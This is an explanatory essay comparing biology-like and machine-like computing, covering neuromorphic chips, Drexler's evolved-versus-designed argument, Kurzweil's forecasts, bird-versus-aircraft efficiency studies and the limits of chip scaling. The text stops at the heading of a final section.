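# Whether future computers will be more like living things or more like machines

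## What would make a computer biology-like or machine-like?

A computer is a physical system that takes in information, transforms it by some rule and produces a result. Nearly all computers today, including those that run artificial intelligence (AI), do this with digital circuits on silicon chips. A human brain also processes information, but it uses living cells and runs on about 20 watts. Several lines of research borrow from the brain or from other living matter: chips with circuits modelled on nerve cells, hardware that calculates with continuous electrical quantities, cultures of living neurons on electrodes, and proposals for computers with molecule-sized parts. If one of these replaced the ordinary chip, the amount of computation possible per dollar or per unit of energy could change greatly, and many forecasts of advanced AI depend on that amount.

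Whether future computers will be "more like living things" is hard to settle, partly because the phrase has more than one meaning. For example, a chip can imitate nerve cells without containing any living matter, and a neural network can be produced by a process rather like learning but still run on ordinary silicon. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how chips and nerve cells work.

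### Chips and nerve cells

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, a circuit whose output follows from its inputs by a fixed rule. For instance, an AND gate outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, gates can add, multiply and compare numbers, and a chip with billions of transistors can run any program that fits in its memory. A regular electrical pulse, called the clock, synchronizes the gates.

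Such a circuit is digital because it treats every voltage within a certain range as the same symbol. If a slightly weak 1 goes into a gate, a clean 1 comes out. The physicist Gershenfeld (2019), in *Morphogenesis for the Design of Design*, holds that "digital" really refers to this restoring of states, more than to the ones and zeros. As long as noise stays below a threshold, errors fall exponentially as the physical resources behind each symbol increase linearly. In an analog circuit, the voltage or current itself represents the quantity, so 0.62 volts and 0.63 volts mean different things. Analog hardware can need far fewer parts (joining two wires adds two currents, while a digital adder needs dozens of transistors or more), but noise enters the answer and can build up from one step to the next.

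Most computers also keep memory and processor apart, an arrangement named after the mathematician John von Neumann. The memory holds data and instructions, and a shared set of wires, the bus, carries them to the processor and back. *Neuromorphic Computing* (Jung, Kalcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the bus as a bottleneck that has worsened as processors became faster and memories larger. This traffic takes energy as well as time, and *2022 roadmap on neuromorphic computing and engineering* (Christensen, 2022) attributes a large part of these computers' power consumption to it.

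A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images for games, but the chips turned out to suit neural networks, which mostly multiply and add long lists of numbers. A GPU still has to fetch those numbers from memory. GPUs and ordinary processors are both conventional chips, meaning digital chips made of silicon.

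A neuron, or nerve cell, by contrast, receives signals from other neurons at synapses, junctions where activity in one cell raises or lowers the voltage of the next. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, along its output fibre to further synapses. Synapses differ in strength, and neuroscientists consider changes in their strength a main basis of learning. An adult brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, each with up to thousands of synapses, according to EMD Group's *From ENIAC to brainiac*. The brain does not have separate parts for storage and computation.

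Engineers have copied the spike in a simplified form. IBM's *What is neuromorphic computing?* explains that each unit in a spiking neural network accumulates charge from its inputs, sends a pulse when the charge reaches a threshold, and otherwise slowly loses that charge. If a unit has a threshold of 1 and each input pulse adds 0.4, three pulses in quick succession make it fire, but the same three spread over a longer time do not, because charge leaks away between them. The timing of pulses therefore carries information, which it does not in most of the neural networks behind current AI.

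### Material, operation and making

Someone who calls a computer biology-like may be talking about its material, how it operates, or how it came to exist.

The simplest criterion is material. A computation's substrate, the physical stuff it runs on, may be silicon and metal, living cells, or molecules in water.

Operation covers what the hardware does from moment to moment. At the machine-like end, a clock drives every step and the same input gives the same output. At the biology-like end, there is no central clock. Each unit acts when a signal reaches it (engineers call this event-driven), and its response varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. The biology-like label groups several properties that need not occur together. Jung and colleagues list analog computation among the traits of neuromorphic chips, which are electronic chips with circuits or an organisation modelled on neurons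 and synapses, and give Intel's Loihi as an example. Loihi is event-driven, but its circuits are digital. Biological processes can also be very accurate. Gershenfeld notes that an ordinary chemical reaction does well if it goes wrong one time in a hundred. The ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins in cells, makes about one error in 10,000 steps, and DNA copying, which has an extra correction stage, makes about one in 100 million.

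In-memory computing uses a machine-like material in a biology-like way by doing arithmetic where the data are stored. In the analog version, each stored number is the conductance of a tiny component, meaning how easily it lets current through. Applying a voltage to the component produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up. The chip can therefore multiply and sum a whole column of numbers without moving any of them to a processor. If the brain owes its efficiency to storing and computing in one place, that is a reason to change how silicon operates, but not yet a reason to compute with living cells.

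A computer can also be biology-like or machine-like in how it is made, which is the meaning people overlook most often. Engineers specify a conventional chip down to its wires, and a factory produces it from the plan. A brain develops without such a plan. Evolution shaped the genome, the body grew from a single cell, and experience adjusted the synapses.

### Drexler's argument about evolved and designed systems

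K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to popularise the idea of molecular nanotechnology, drew this contrast in a 1989 paper, *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems*. He distinguished organic-style systems, which are like organisms, from mechanical-style systems, which are like machines, and argued that designers can produce some things that natural selection could not.

Drexler's own summary, in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, is that a system that evolves must be able to tolerate sizeable, uncoordinated changes to its structure with some regularity, and must occasionally benefit from one. To tolerate such changes, the system has to keep working and competing with its rivals after each one. Organisms must meet this condition, and Drexler holds that doing so has shaped how they are organised and how they develop. Designers do not have to meet it, because they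 can change many parts at once, and a half-finished design can be useful as an idea even if it would fail as an object.

A wider pipe needs wider fittings, valves and supports, and the system leaks until all of them match. An engineer can make all these changes at once by redrawing the plan. If the change took ten alterations, and each arose independently by chance in one copy out of a million, all ten would appear together in one copy out of 10^60.

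Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, restates Drexler's distinctions between how mechanical and biological systems are built. Mechanical systems move materials through fixed channels, while organisms rely mostly on diffusion. A mechanical part must have an exact shape, but a compartment in a cell works as long as its membrane is unbroken and holds the right contents. Machines are assembled in a set order from parts with fixed structures. In a growing organism, matching molecules find one another by random motion, and the parts adapt to their neighbours. Most of these organic traits help an organism survive small changes. For example, a tissue that grows to fit its surroundings can cope when the bone next to it becomes longer. Freitas advocated mechanical devices and also claimed that they would outperform biology, but he granted that no working prototype existed in 1998, so that claim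 rests on calculation.

The argument also bears on whether machines that copy themselves would evolve. Drexler thought they would not, or at least not by accident. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his view that an evolving molecular machine would be "a distinct and challenging goal". It also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that human designs tend to contain precise patterns that break easily, so a random error is unlikely to produce another working design.

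In a short comment, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, identifies a gap in the reasoning. Mutations happen in the genome, not in the body. Evolution needs workable designs to lie close together in the space where variation occurs, which doesn't directly limit the body. If a machine grew from a highly compressed code, changing one digit could widen the pipe, fittings, valves and supports together, because the construction process would coordinate them. A body in the mechanical style could therefore evolve.

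Genomes seem to work somewhat in this way. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to the compressed code inside an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and learns to rebuild something similar. In an embryo, the cells do the rebuilding. They reject the popular picture of the genome as a blueprint, in which each part of the plan corresponds to a part of the product, because the genome does not hold enough information to specify the number, position and type of every cell. Gershenfeld notes that no stretch of DNA records that a person has five fingers, yet a developmental program produces them. *Facilitated Variation*, which takes up a theory of the biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart, describes organisms as built so that small mutations are likely to produce large, useful changes in the body.

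Engineers also design systems so that one change produces many coordinated changes. *Engineering and evolvability* (Calcott, 2014) describes large software systems in which a change in one place requires matching changes in many others. Programmers who make those changes by hand eventually miss one, and the system fails. To prevent this, they can add a step to the automatic process that turns source code into a running program, so that a single edit in a central place generates all the matching changes. Calcott also doubts that designers are as free as the contrast with evolution suggests. Software engineers usually modify inherited code without knowing what later versions will need, and their products carry vestigial parts much as organisms do.

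The objection is logically sound but applies less widely in practice. Gershenfeld, who admires developmental programs, says that almost any change to a genome is either inconsequential or fatal, and that the genes that lay out the body are a curated exception. Even in limbs, the coordination can be incomplete. Some lizards of the genus *Brachymeles* have regained digits that their ancestors lost, but *Distinct patterning responses of wing and leg neuromuscular systems* notes that the matching muscles do not always return with them. The comment from the Foresight Institute also leaves aside the fact that the coordinating process itself had to evolve, through steps that each left a living animal. Drexler's contrast therefore holds up fairly well as an account of what evolution has tended to produce, but it does not prove that an evolved thing must be soft and adaptable or a designed one brittle.

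### Five kinds of hardware compared

What a computer is made of, how it works and how it is made can vary separately, so real and proposed computers mix biology-like and machine-like features. The molecular mechanical computer in the table is a proposed design in which rigid, molecule-sized parts would compute by moving between fixed positions.

| Example | Material | Operation | Making |
|---|---|---|---|
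| GPU running a trained neural network | Silicon: machine-like | Clocked and digital: machine-like | Chip specified, network trained: mixed |
| Spiking chip | Silicon: machine-like | Event-driven, digital or partly analog: partly biology-like | Chip specified, connection strengths usually trained: mixed |
| Analog in-memory chip | Silicon, often with added memory materials: machine-like | Noisy, computes where data are stored: partly biology-like | Chip specified, stored numbers usually trained: mixed |
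| Dish of nerve cells | Living cells on electrodes: mostly biology-like | Spiking and noisy: biology-like | Cells evolved and grown, electrodes specified: mostly biology-like |
| Molecular mechanical computer | Rigid molecular parts: machine-like | Discrete and exact by design: machine-like | Specified and assembled: machine-like |

The GPU is the most important case at present because most AI runs on it, and it is less purely machine-like than it looks. An artificial neural network is a program whose "neurons" are sums and whose "synapses" are numbers called weights, of which a large model has many billions. Engineers choose the number of layers, the training data and the learning rule, but the weights are set by training. Training starts from random values, measures how far the output is from the target, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the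 weights slightly and repeats the cycle a vast number of times. The resulting network can seldom be understood as a list of parts with functions. Mitchell and Cheney say that the code an autoencoder learns often has little direct relation to the features of the objects it encodes, which is why they compare the genome to a trained network.

By Drexler's test, then, one piece of equipment contains both styles. Rounding every weight to fewer digits usually costs a network little accuracy, and engineers do it routinely to save memory, whereas one misplaced connection in the chip's arithmetic circuits can spoil every result that passes through them. (Tolerance of faults is not peculiar to evolved or trained things, though. A reader of Futurismic objected that his computer, too, carried on with a damaged disk and a failed cable.)

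Training also differs from evolution. *How evolution learns to generalise* draws a parallel between evolvability and generalisation, the ability of a learning system to handle cases it has not met before. But mutations arise independently of one another, while the training calculation adjusts each weight taking all the others into account. Training therefore takes small steps, as evolution does, but coordinates them, as a designer would. Mitchell and Cheney leave open the question of how evolution manages without such a calculation. Unlike the synapses of a brain, the finished weights are digital numbers that anyone with access can copy exactly to another machine.

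## Have machines usually overtaken biological designs?

Drexler's contrast between evolved and designed systems doesn't settle which kind performs better. Machines have overtaken biological designs in some ways but not others. Cars replaced horses and aircraft fly faster than any bird, but airliners can't land on branches and cars can't heal. People who expect computers to stay machine-like often cite the machines' successes to argue that chips should surpass brains too. How relevant such cases are to computers depends on which ones we pick and what we measure.

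### The 2002 debate

In April 2002 the Foresight Institute staged a debate called "BioFuture vs. MachineFuture" in Palo Alto, California. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued for the machine future against Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine, technology and society at UCLA. The debate was about the human future as a whole, not just computers. According to the institute's announcement, Stock expected parents to screen and alter their children's genes, and thought people would mostly wear their computers rather than implant them. Kurzweil expected machines to join the brain routinely by 2030, and the nonbiological part of a person to be far more powerful than the biological part by 2040.

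Stock and Kurzweil hardly disagreed about the computers themselves, and neither argued for making them from living matter. Reason's *What's the purpose of life?* quotes Stock's doubt about "a migration to a non-organic substrate" any time soon, but he meant a migration of people. Yudkowsky (2002), who was in the audience and thought Kurzweil lost, reported on a mailing list that Stock had argued that pure AI would have a tremendous advantage over biology. By this account, Stock expected machines to pull ahead so fast, and joining brains to computers to be so hard, that humans would stay biological because they had no alternative. Kurzweil held that AI would never pull ahead, because humans and machines would merge. According to Reason, he said that nonbiological intelligence would eventually dominate, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's account if that intelligence is already part of people.

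Kurzweil claimed that, historically, natural technologies come first and synthetic ones overtake them. He predicted two decades of biotechnology from the start of the century, then two of a blend of biology and nanotechnology, after which the nonbiological part would keep growing and biology would not. *Green or Gray?* (2002), an article by the law professor Glenn Reynolds in Tech Central Station, illustrated the idea with a horse and a car. A car waits without food or water and goes where its driver steers it, while a horse may stop to eat. But people rode horses long before they could build cars, since they only had to find an animal that could already run, and the first few generations of cars were not much better than horses. Reynolds added that a horse, unlike a car, could take a drunk owner home by itself. Driverless taxis have since removed that advantage in the cities where they operate.

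Finney (2002), a programmer on the same mailing list as Yudkowsky, gave an explanation for the pattern that does not require machines to be better designs. Nobody can know the full effect of changing a child's genes until the child grows up about 20 years later, while chipmakers can release and test a new product far sooner. This is a good argument about altering people, but it applies only partly to biological computers, because a dish of nerve cells takes weeks or months to grow. Finney also wrongly expected full nanotechnology around 2020.

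### How Kurzweil's dates have fared

In another talk at the same gathering, *Technology in the 21st Century*, Kurzweil (2002) predicted that by 2010 people would have fast internet connections at all times, computers would "disappear" into clothing and eyeglasses, displays would write images directly onto the retina, and virtual personalities would be a primary way of using a computer. Smartphones had made the first prediction roughly true by 2010. Conversing with a computer became common only in the 2020s, and retinal displays are still rare.

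His later dates are now close enough to check. Reason reports that he expected human-level intelligence in a $1,000 computer by 2029, and molecule-sized circuits arranged in three dimensions by 2030. He also put the computation of all human brains at 10^26 operations per second and expected machines to pass that total in the 2020s. He assumed 10^10 people, so each brain accounts for 10^16 operations per second. (Estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of thousands, but this was his own figure.)

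In 2026, $1,000 buys about one good consumer graphics card. Nvidia launched its RTX 5080 in January 2025 at $999, though shops have often charged more. The card performs about 5.6 x 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or about 1/180 of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. Nvidia advertises a much higher figure, 1.8 x 10^15, by counting operations on 4-bit numbers and assuming that the card can skip half of them because they involve zeros. Even that generous figure is only between a fifth and a sixth of Kurzweil's estimate.

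The three remaining years may not be enough. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* suggests that the cost of computation halves about every two and a half years, but notes that it had recently fallen more slowly. At the faster rate, $1,000 would buy a little over twice as much by the end of 2029, which is still too little on either count. The result is similar for rented computing. Alexander's figure for 2020 is 10^17 operations per dollar, so $1,000 then paid for less than three hours of computing at 10^16 operations per second. If costs have halved every two and a half years since, $1,000 now pays for about 15 hours.

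The prediction about humanity's total looks much less accurate. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Reaching 10^26 would take 100 billion of them, or more than ten for each person alive, but manufacturers sell such chips by the million. As for molecule-sized circuits, memory makers already stack hundreds of layers, but the transistors that do the calculating still mostly lie in a single layer and are much larger than a small molecule.

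Kurzweil can fairly reply that the trend matters more than the date, and this is the best part of his case. A $1,000 computer in 2002 performed somewhat under 10^10 operations per second. The same money now buys several thousand times more, while brains have not changed. But a machine that performs as many operations per second as a brain does not necessarily have a brain's abilities, and the strongest AI systems of 2026 run on data-centre hardware that costs far more than $1,000.

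### Birds and aircraft

Flight is the most common comparison between machines and biological designs. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, studied it in the hope of learning how engineered minds might compare with evolved ones. Its *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) scored two animals and nine machines on the distance they fly per unit of energy, and then on that distance multiplied by their weight, to account for heavier flyers moving more. The table gives some of the results, and its last row shows an aircraft that the group added in 2022.

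| Flyer | Weight x distance per joule (kg·m/J) | Distance per kilojoule (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aircraft) | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, as published | 111.7 | 1,490 |

In the 2020 version, animals led on both measures, and Katja Grace, who edited the study, wrote in *flights of wonder* that evolution "mostly won." With weight included, the albatross beat the best machine, the 747, by a factor of 2 to 8. On distance alone, the butterfly was 3,000 to 20,000 times better than the model aircraft, which had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel.

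Most of the butterfly's lead comes from its size. It weighs about half a gram, so it needs little energy to stay up. When energy use is adjusted for weight, the 747 does better than the butterfly. However, this weight includes the flyer itself, so an albatross gets full credit for carrying only its own body, even though an airline needs to carry passengers or cargo to make money.

In October 2022, AI Impacts added the Zephyr S, a light, unmanned, solar-powered aircraft, to its comparison. This put engineers ahead of evolution by a factor of about 50 on weight times distance, and cut evolution's lead on distance alone to a factor of about 200.

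The calculation behind this reversal is questionable. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 km that the aircraft flew by the energy in one full charge of its batteries (24 kg at 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or about 37,600 kilojoules). But the Zephyr recharges in flight. Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* describes aircraft that run on sunlight alone and store some of its energy in rechargeable form. Dividing by a single charge doubles the score whenever the flight lasts twice as long, so the score does not measure efficiency.

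AI Impacts also gives the length of the flight as 26 days. According to the US Army notice it quotes, 26 days was the previous record, and the new flight lasted 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. If the Zephyr emptied its batteries once a night, it used about 62 charges. Its score then falls to about 24 metres per kilojoule, or 1.8 kg·m/J, and further if we count the sunlight that drove its motors by day. That is within or below the albatross's range. The correction is rough, because the batteries may not have run down fully each night, and AI Impacts also leaves out the free energy that the albatross takes from the wind. The two are probably about level, and the 50-fold lead for engineers is unreliable.

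### Kokotajlo's argument from engines

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, draws a different lesson from flight. He disputes the argument that AI to match the brain must be far away because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. He imagines a similar argument about flight in the late 1800s. A sceptic lists things that birds can do and machines cannot, such as flapping, soaring without effort, steering through gusts and regrowing feathers. An optimist replies that the key variable is engine power per unit of weight, and that once engines match bird muscle, inventors will need only a few years to work out the rest.

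Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key to powered flight before he had the data. He then hired an assistant to collect figures for historical engines, and found that their ratio had reached that of bird muscle around the time the Wright brothers flew. He thinks the Wrights' insight and experiments determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

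He gives two reasons why the analogy might extend to AI. The first is that having more of the key resource makes the design problem easier. With engines 100 times more powerful for their weight, even a crude frame with a few rotors would fly. He does not claim that extra power would rescue every design. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would have failed with any engine. For AI, he takes the key resources to be network size and training length.

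Secondly, evolution would have made brains intricate and efficient even if a large, simple network could do the same work. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal, and an animal with a childhood ten times longer would be much more likely to die before it could breed. Evolution therefore favours efficient circuits and inborn instincts. Engineers do not face those pressures, so the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence that they need to copy it.

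The AI Impacts figures support part of this. The Wright Flyer flew even though its weight times distance per joule was only about a fiftieth of the albatross's. *brains planes blimps and algorithms* adds that the Wrights studied birds closely and kept the wing, but not the feathers or the flapping. If computers follow the same course, chips could borrow an idea or two from the brain and otherwise remain machine-like.

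Kokotajlo is open to arguments from biology, but he says a critic has to show both that AI needs a certain property of the brain and that engineers will not get it soon after they can build large enough systems and train them enough. He offers an example based on how little data humans need to learn. He calls it a good argument but isn't yet persuaded, partly because a writer in 1895 could have said something equally plausible about the energy efficiency of birds. Flight did not require low energy use because petrol stored plenty of energy and was cheap. The history of flight doesn't show whether electricity will be plentiful enough for AI.

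Kokotajlo's data are also incomplete. For many steam engines he had only the weight of the whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. Power-to-weight is the key variable only if we don't count balloons as flight, since they carried people in 1783 without an engine. He calls the case weak evidence and asks for a study of whether flight was typical. AI since then has developed more or less as his optimist would expect. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which also relied on scale, with predicting the AI boom. But AI advanced on conventional chips with ample power, so we can infer little from this about what would happen if power ran short.

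### Three cases on five measures

Travel on land and the collection of sunlight give results as mixed as those for flight.

On land, how well machines compare with animals depends largely on the ground. *Terrestrial Bioinspired Robots*, a recent review, finds wheels and tracks efficient on prepared surfaces but much less capable on mountains, rubble and soft soil, where animals have evolved ways to cope. According to *Minimally Actuated Walking* (2018), legged robots such as Honda's Asimo had motors at least three to five times more efficient than mammalian muscle, yet could use well over ten times as much energy as a human to walk, largely because of how the whole body moved. In 2023, *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* gave the top speed of Atlas, one of the best humanoid robots of the time, as 2.5 metres per second, against about 3 for a healthy young adult jogging.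 Newer robots may well be faster.

Solar panels capture the energy in sunlight more efficiently than plants do. Commercial panels turn roughly a fifth of the light that hits them into electricity, while crops typically store one or two per cent of it as plant matter. Panels stay ahead even if the electricity is turned into fuel, which wastes a good deal of it. Leaves, however, are hundreds of times lighter per square metre, and plants can grow quickly. Some floating plants double their mass in about two days, whereas a panel takes about a year to return the energy that went into making it.

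| Measure | Flight | Travel on land | Collecting sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Aircraft | Car on a road; animal on rubble | Panel (more power per area) |
| Load | Aircraft | Truck on a road; pack animal on broken ground | No direct equivalent, though the leaf is far lighter |
| Energy | Albatross about level with the best machine; butterfly far ahead on distance alone | Probably wheels on a road; animals among walkers | Panel |
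| Self-repair | Bird | Horse | Plant |
| Manufacture | Bird grows from food; aircraft needs a large supply chain | Horse needs only feed but takes years; factory assembles a car in about a day | Plant |

Machines are better at speed and carrying loads, organisms are better at self-repair and usually at manufacture, and either could be better on energy. The car won in practice because buyers cared most about speed and load, and because governments built roads for it. Data centres support chips much as roads support cars, by supplying steady power, cooling and technicians who replace failed parts, so self-repair is worth little there. It would be worth more in a device that has to work for decades inside a body or far from any technician.

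Opponents of a technology can influence its development, as can buyers. Reynolds expected opponents of genetic engineering to push development towards machines without meaning to, because people who object to "tinkering with life" do not object to tinkering with robots. Kurzweil made a similar point in the debate. But Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, told the same gathering that machine enhancement would become just as controversial.

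### What the comparisons can support

Few careful comparisons of this kind exist. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 problems that engineers and evolution have both worked on, from adhesion to pumping blood, and proposes to record how long engineers took to match nature on each. The page still describes the project as unfinished and without results. AI Impacts also says it chose its flyers informally and included several of the planes "for reasons that are now obscure." Adding one aircraft reversed a conclusion, so treating the sample as representative would be unwise.

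People also choose their examples after they know the outcome. They think of the horse and the car because the car won. They don't cite artificial kidneys, because even after decades of engineering, patients still prefer a transplant. A fair test would require choosing the problems and the measures before looking at the results.

*On neuromechanical approaches for the study of biological and robotic grasp* (2017) points out that engineers can also optimise a machine for a well-defined function, while organisms use strategies that are good enough for many purposes at once. An albatross has to find food, court a mate and raise a chick as well as fly. If an aircraft matches it in the air, this shows that engineers can do well on one narrow goal, but not that they could design a better bird overall. The comparison may still be useful for computers, since a buyer may want only one of the many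 things that a brain does.

Forecasters have nonetheless based numerical estimates on such comparisons. According to Alexander, Cotra's report compared a range of evolved and designed systems, as well as existing AI and animals, and on that basis assumed that human-level AI would need ten times the brain's computation. This only works if the gap between nature and engineering is fairly similar across fields. In the 2020 figures for flight alone, evolution led by a factor of 2 to 8 on one measure and 3,000 to 20,000 on the other. A factor of ten may be a reasonable guess, but the historical cases do not establish it.

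Engineers have repeatedly built useful machines that were less efficient than organisms and did not resemble them much, so a computer need not be like a living thing to do a brain's work. It is much harder to infer from these cases when computers will do that work, or that machines will outperform organisms on every measure.

### Are technology and biology converging?

A third view is that machines and living things should not be treated as rivals, because they are becoming more alike. Danny Hillis, inventor of an early massively parallel computer called the Connection Machine, argues this in *Biology and technology become increasingly alike*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016. He could take his first car apart and understand every piece, whereas a mechanic today replaces whichever module a test machine identifies. People get a computer to draw a picture much as farmers got beans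 to grow, without knowing how it happens. Meanwhile, biologists edit the bean's genes, and patients wear hearing aids and pacemakers.

A trained neural network is a better example than his car. A mechanic may not understand a car's module, but the engineers who designed it do, whereas the developers of a neural network may not fully understand how it works. The way AI is made has therefore already moved some way towards biology, even though it runs on ordinary silicon.

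Even so, the resemblance to brains is easy to overstate. In Quanta Magazine (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks and "aren't wired up like that at all." According to the article, the two have diverged, and artificial networks lack the brain's variety of neurons and complex connections, but researchers in both fields still expect to learn from comparing them.

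Predictions that the hardware will converge are mostly opinion so far. In 2013, Scientific American's *Computing in 2165* asked well-known technologists about computers 150 years ahead. Hillis said that they might not be electronic. The historian George Dyson predicted that most important computation would be analog, though he also guaranteed that any prediction would be wrong. Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, thought that hardware might run many processes at once without a central clock, as the brain does, but suspected that conventional structures would remain better for some computations.

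## How much further can conventional chips shrink and save energy?

Cerf's guess that conventional structures will remain better for some computations is easier to judge if we know how much those structures can still improve. For six decades, chips got better mainly because manufacturers made the same kinds of parts smaller. Manufacturers still shrink parts, but this now accounts for a fairly small share of the progress in AI hardware.

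### Why smaller transistors used less energy

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. The trend became known as Moore's law, though it reflects what manufacturers found worth building rather than a law of physics.

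Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why smaller transistors also use less energy. A transistor's control terminal (its gate) and the wire attached to it hold electric charge, much as a tank holds water. Capacitance, written C, is the charge they hold per volt. Each time the voltage V switches on or off, an ordinary circuit loses this much energy as heat:

E = ½CV²

Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension to 0.7 of its former length. Capacitance depends on area divided by the thickness of the insulation, so it falls to 0.49/0.7, or 0.7. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage. If the voltage also falls to 0.7 of its old value, the energy drops to about 0.34 of what it was. If the voltage stays the same, the energy drops only to 0.7. After five such generations, the energy per switch is about 1/210 of the original if the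 voltage falls each time, and about 1/6 if it stays the same.

The shrink fits twice as many transistors into the same area and lets each switch about 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage also falls, each switch uses so much less energy that a square millimetre of chip gives off only as much heat as before, a pattern called Dennard scaling. If the voltage stays the same, the same area gives off twice as much heat.

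Voltage stopped falling at Dennard's pace in about 2005. Chips ran on 5 volts until the early 1990s and on a little over 1 volt by the mid-2000s, but two decades later they still need about 0.7 volts. The obstacle is leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is supposed to be off. To keep a transistor fast at a lower voltage, designers must lower its threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold increases leakage up to tenfold. The 60-millivolt figure comes from the heat energy of the electrons, so shrinking the transistor doesn't change it.

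Leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power when the smallest features measured 1 micrometre to about 10% when they measured 0.1 micrometres, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). (CMOS is the standard type of silicon circuit.) In the early 2000s, industry forecasters predicted that leakage would become the main use of power within the decade. It didn't, partly because manufacturers stopped lowering the voltage and partly because they changed the transistor. In the FinFET, which reached the market in 2012, the strip of silicon that carries the current stands up like a fin, and the gate surrounds it on three sides. This cut leakage by orders of magnitude but did not remove the 60-millivolt rule.

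In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but its "on" current would then be only about four times its "off" current, too small a difference for complex logic. More practical estimates of the lowest useful voltage run from 200 to 500 millivolts. Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that efficiency gains have slowed, with operations per joule doubling every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that.

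### What made AI chips a thousand times faster

AI chips nonetheless became much faster after voltages stopped falling. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), compared the company's 2012 K20X, which performed about 4 trillion operations per second, with its H100, which performs about 4,000 trillion. He split the thousandfold gain into four factors that multiply together.

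| Source of gain | Factor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32-bit numbers gave way to 8-bit ones |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | One instruction now does many multiplications |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | Four generations, from "28 nm" to "5 nm" |
| Sparsity | 2 | The chip skips half the weights if they are zero |

Finer manufacturing thus contributed about an eighth of the gain on a logarithmic scale. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), Nvidia's own account of the talk, contrasts this with the experience of the previous generation of engineers, who could essentially rely on the physics of ever smaller chips.

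Number formats matter so much because a chip multiplies roughly as people do on paper, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Numbers with a quarter as many digits therefore need about a sixteenth of the circuitry. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit numbers with fractional parts takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes 0.2 picojoules.

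Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for the same fixed overhead. Fetching and decoding an instruction, and fetching the numbers it works on, takes about 30 picojoules. If the instruction then does a single multiplication and addition, which together take 1.5 picojoules, the overhead is 20 times the energy used by the arithmetic. Nvidia's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices, do so much arithmetic per instruction that the overhead falls below a fifth of the energy used by the arithmetic.

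The thousandfold figure overstates Nvidia's progress because it compares 32-bit operations with less precise 8-bit ones and assumes that developers have set half the weights to zero. The H100 also draws about three times as much power as the K20X, so operations per joule rose by a factor of about 340. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that the speed of AI hardware in a constant 16-bit format rose 36% a year, or about 22-fold in a decade.

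Engineers can't repeat the largest gains many times. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers can improve efficiency by another factor of about four, and Nvidia's newer chips already provide part of that gain. After a few more such reductions, there are no bits left to remove. Likewise, if overhead already uses less than a fifth as much energy as the useful work, eliminating it would make the chip at most 1.2 times as efficient.

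Dally suggests several ways to get more out of few bits. One is to store each number's logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. In his 8-bit example, this cuts the worst rounding error to 4%, from 33% for ordinary whole numbers. But addition becomes harder, because the chip has to convert the numbers back. Another way is to give each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that one large value doesn't make the chip round all the small ones to zero. An Nvidia test chip using this scaling with 4-bit numbers reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule, compared with Dally's figure of 9 trillion for the H100 at 8 bits. But half of the test chip's inputs were zeros, and its area is only 0.15 square millimetres, about 1/5,000 of the H100's. A chip that small holds very few weights, and a full system would use extra energy to fetch the rest.

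### The latest figures on price and efficiency

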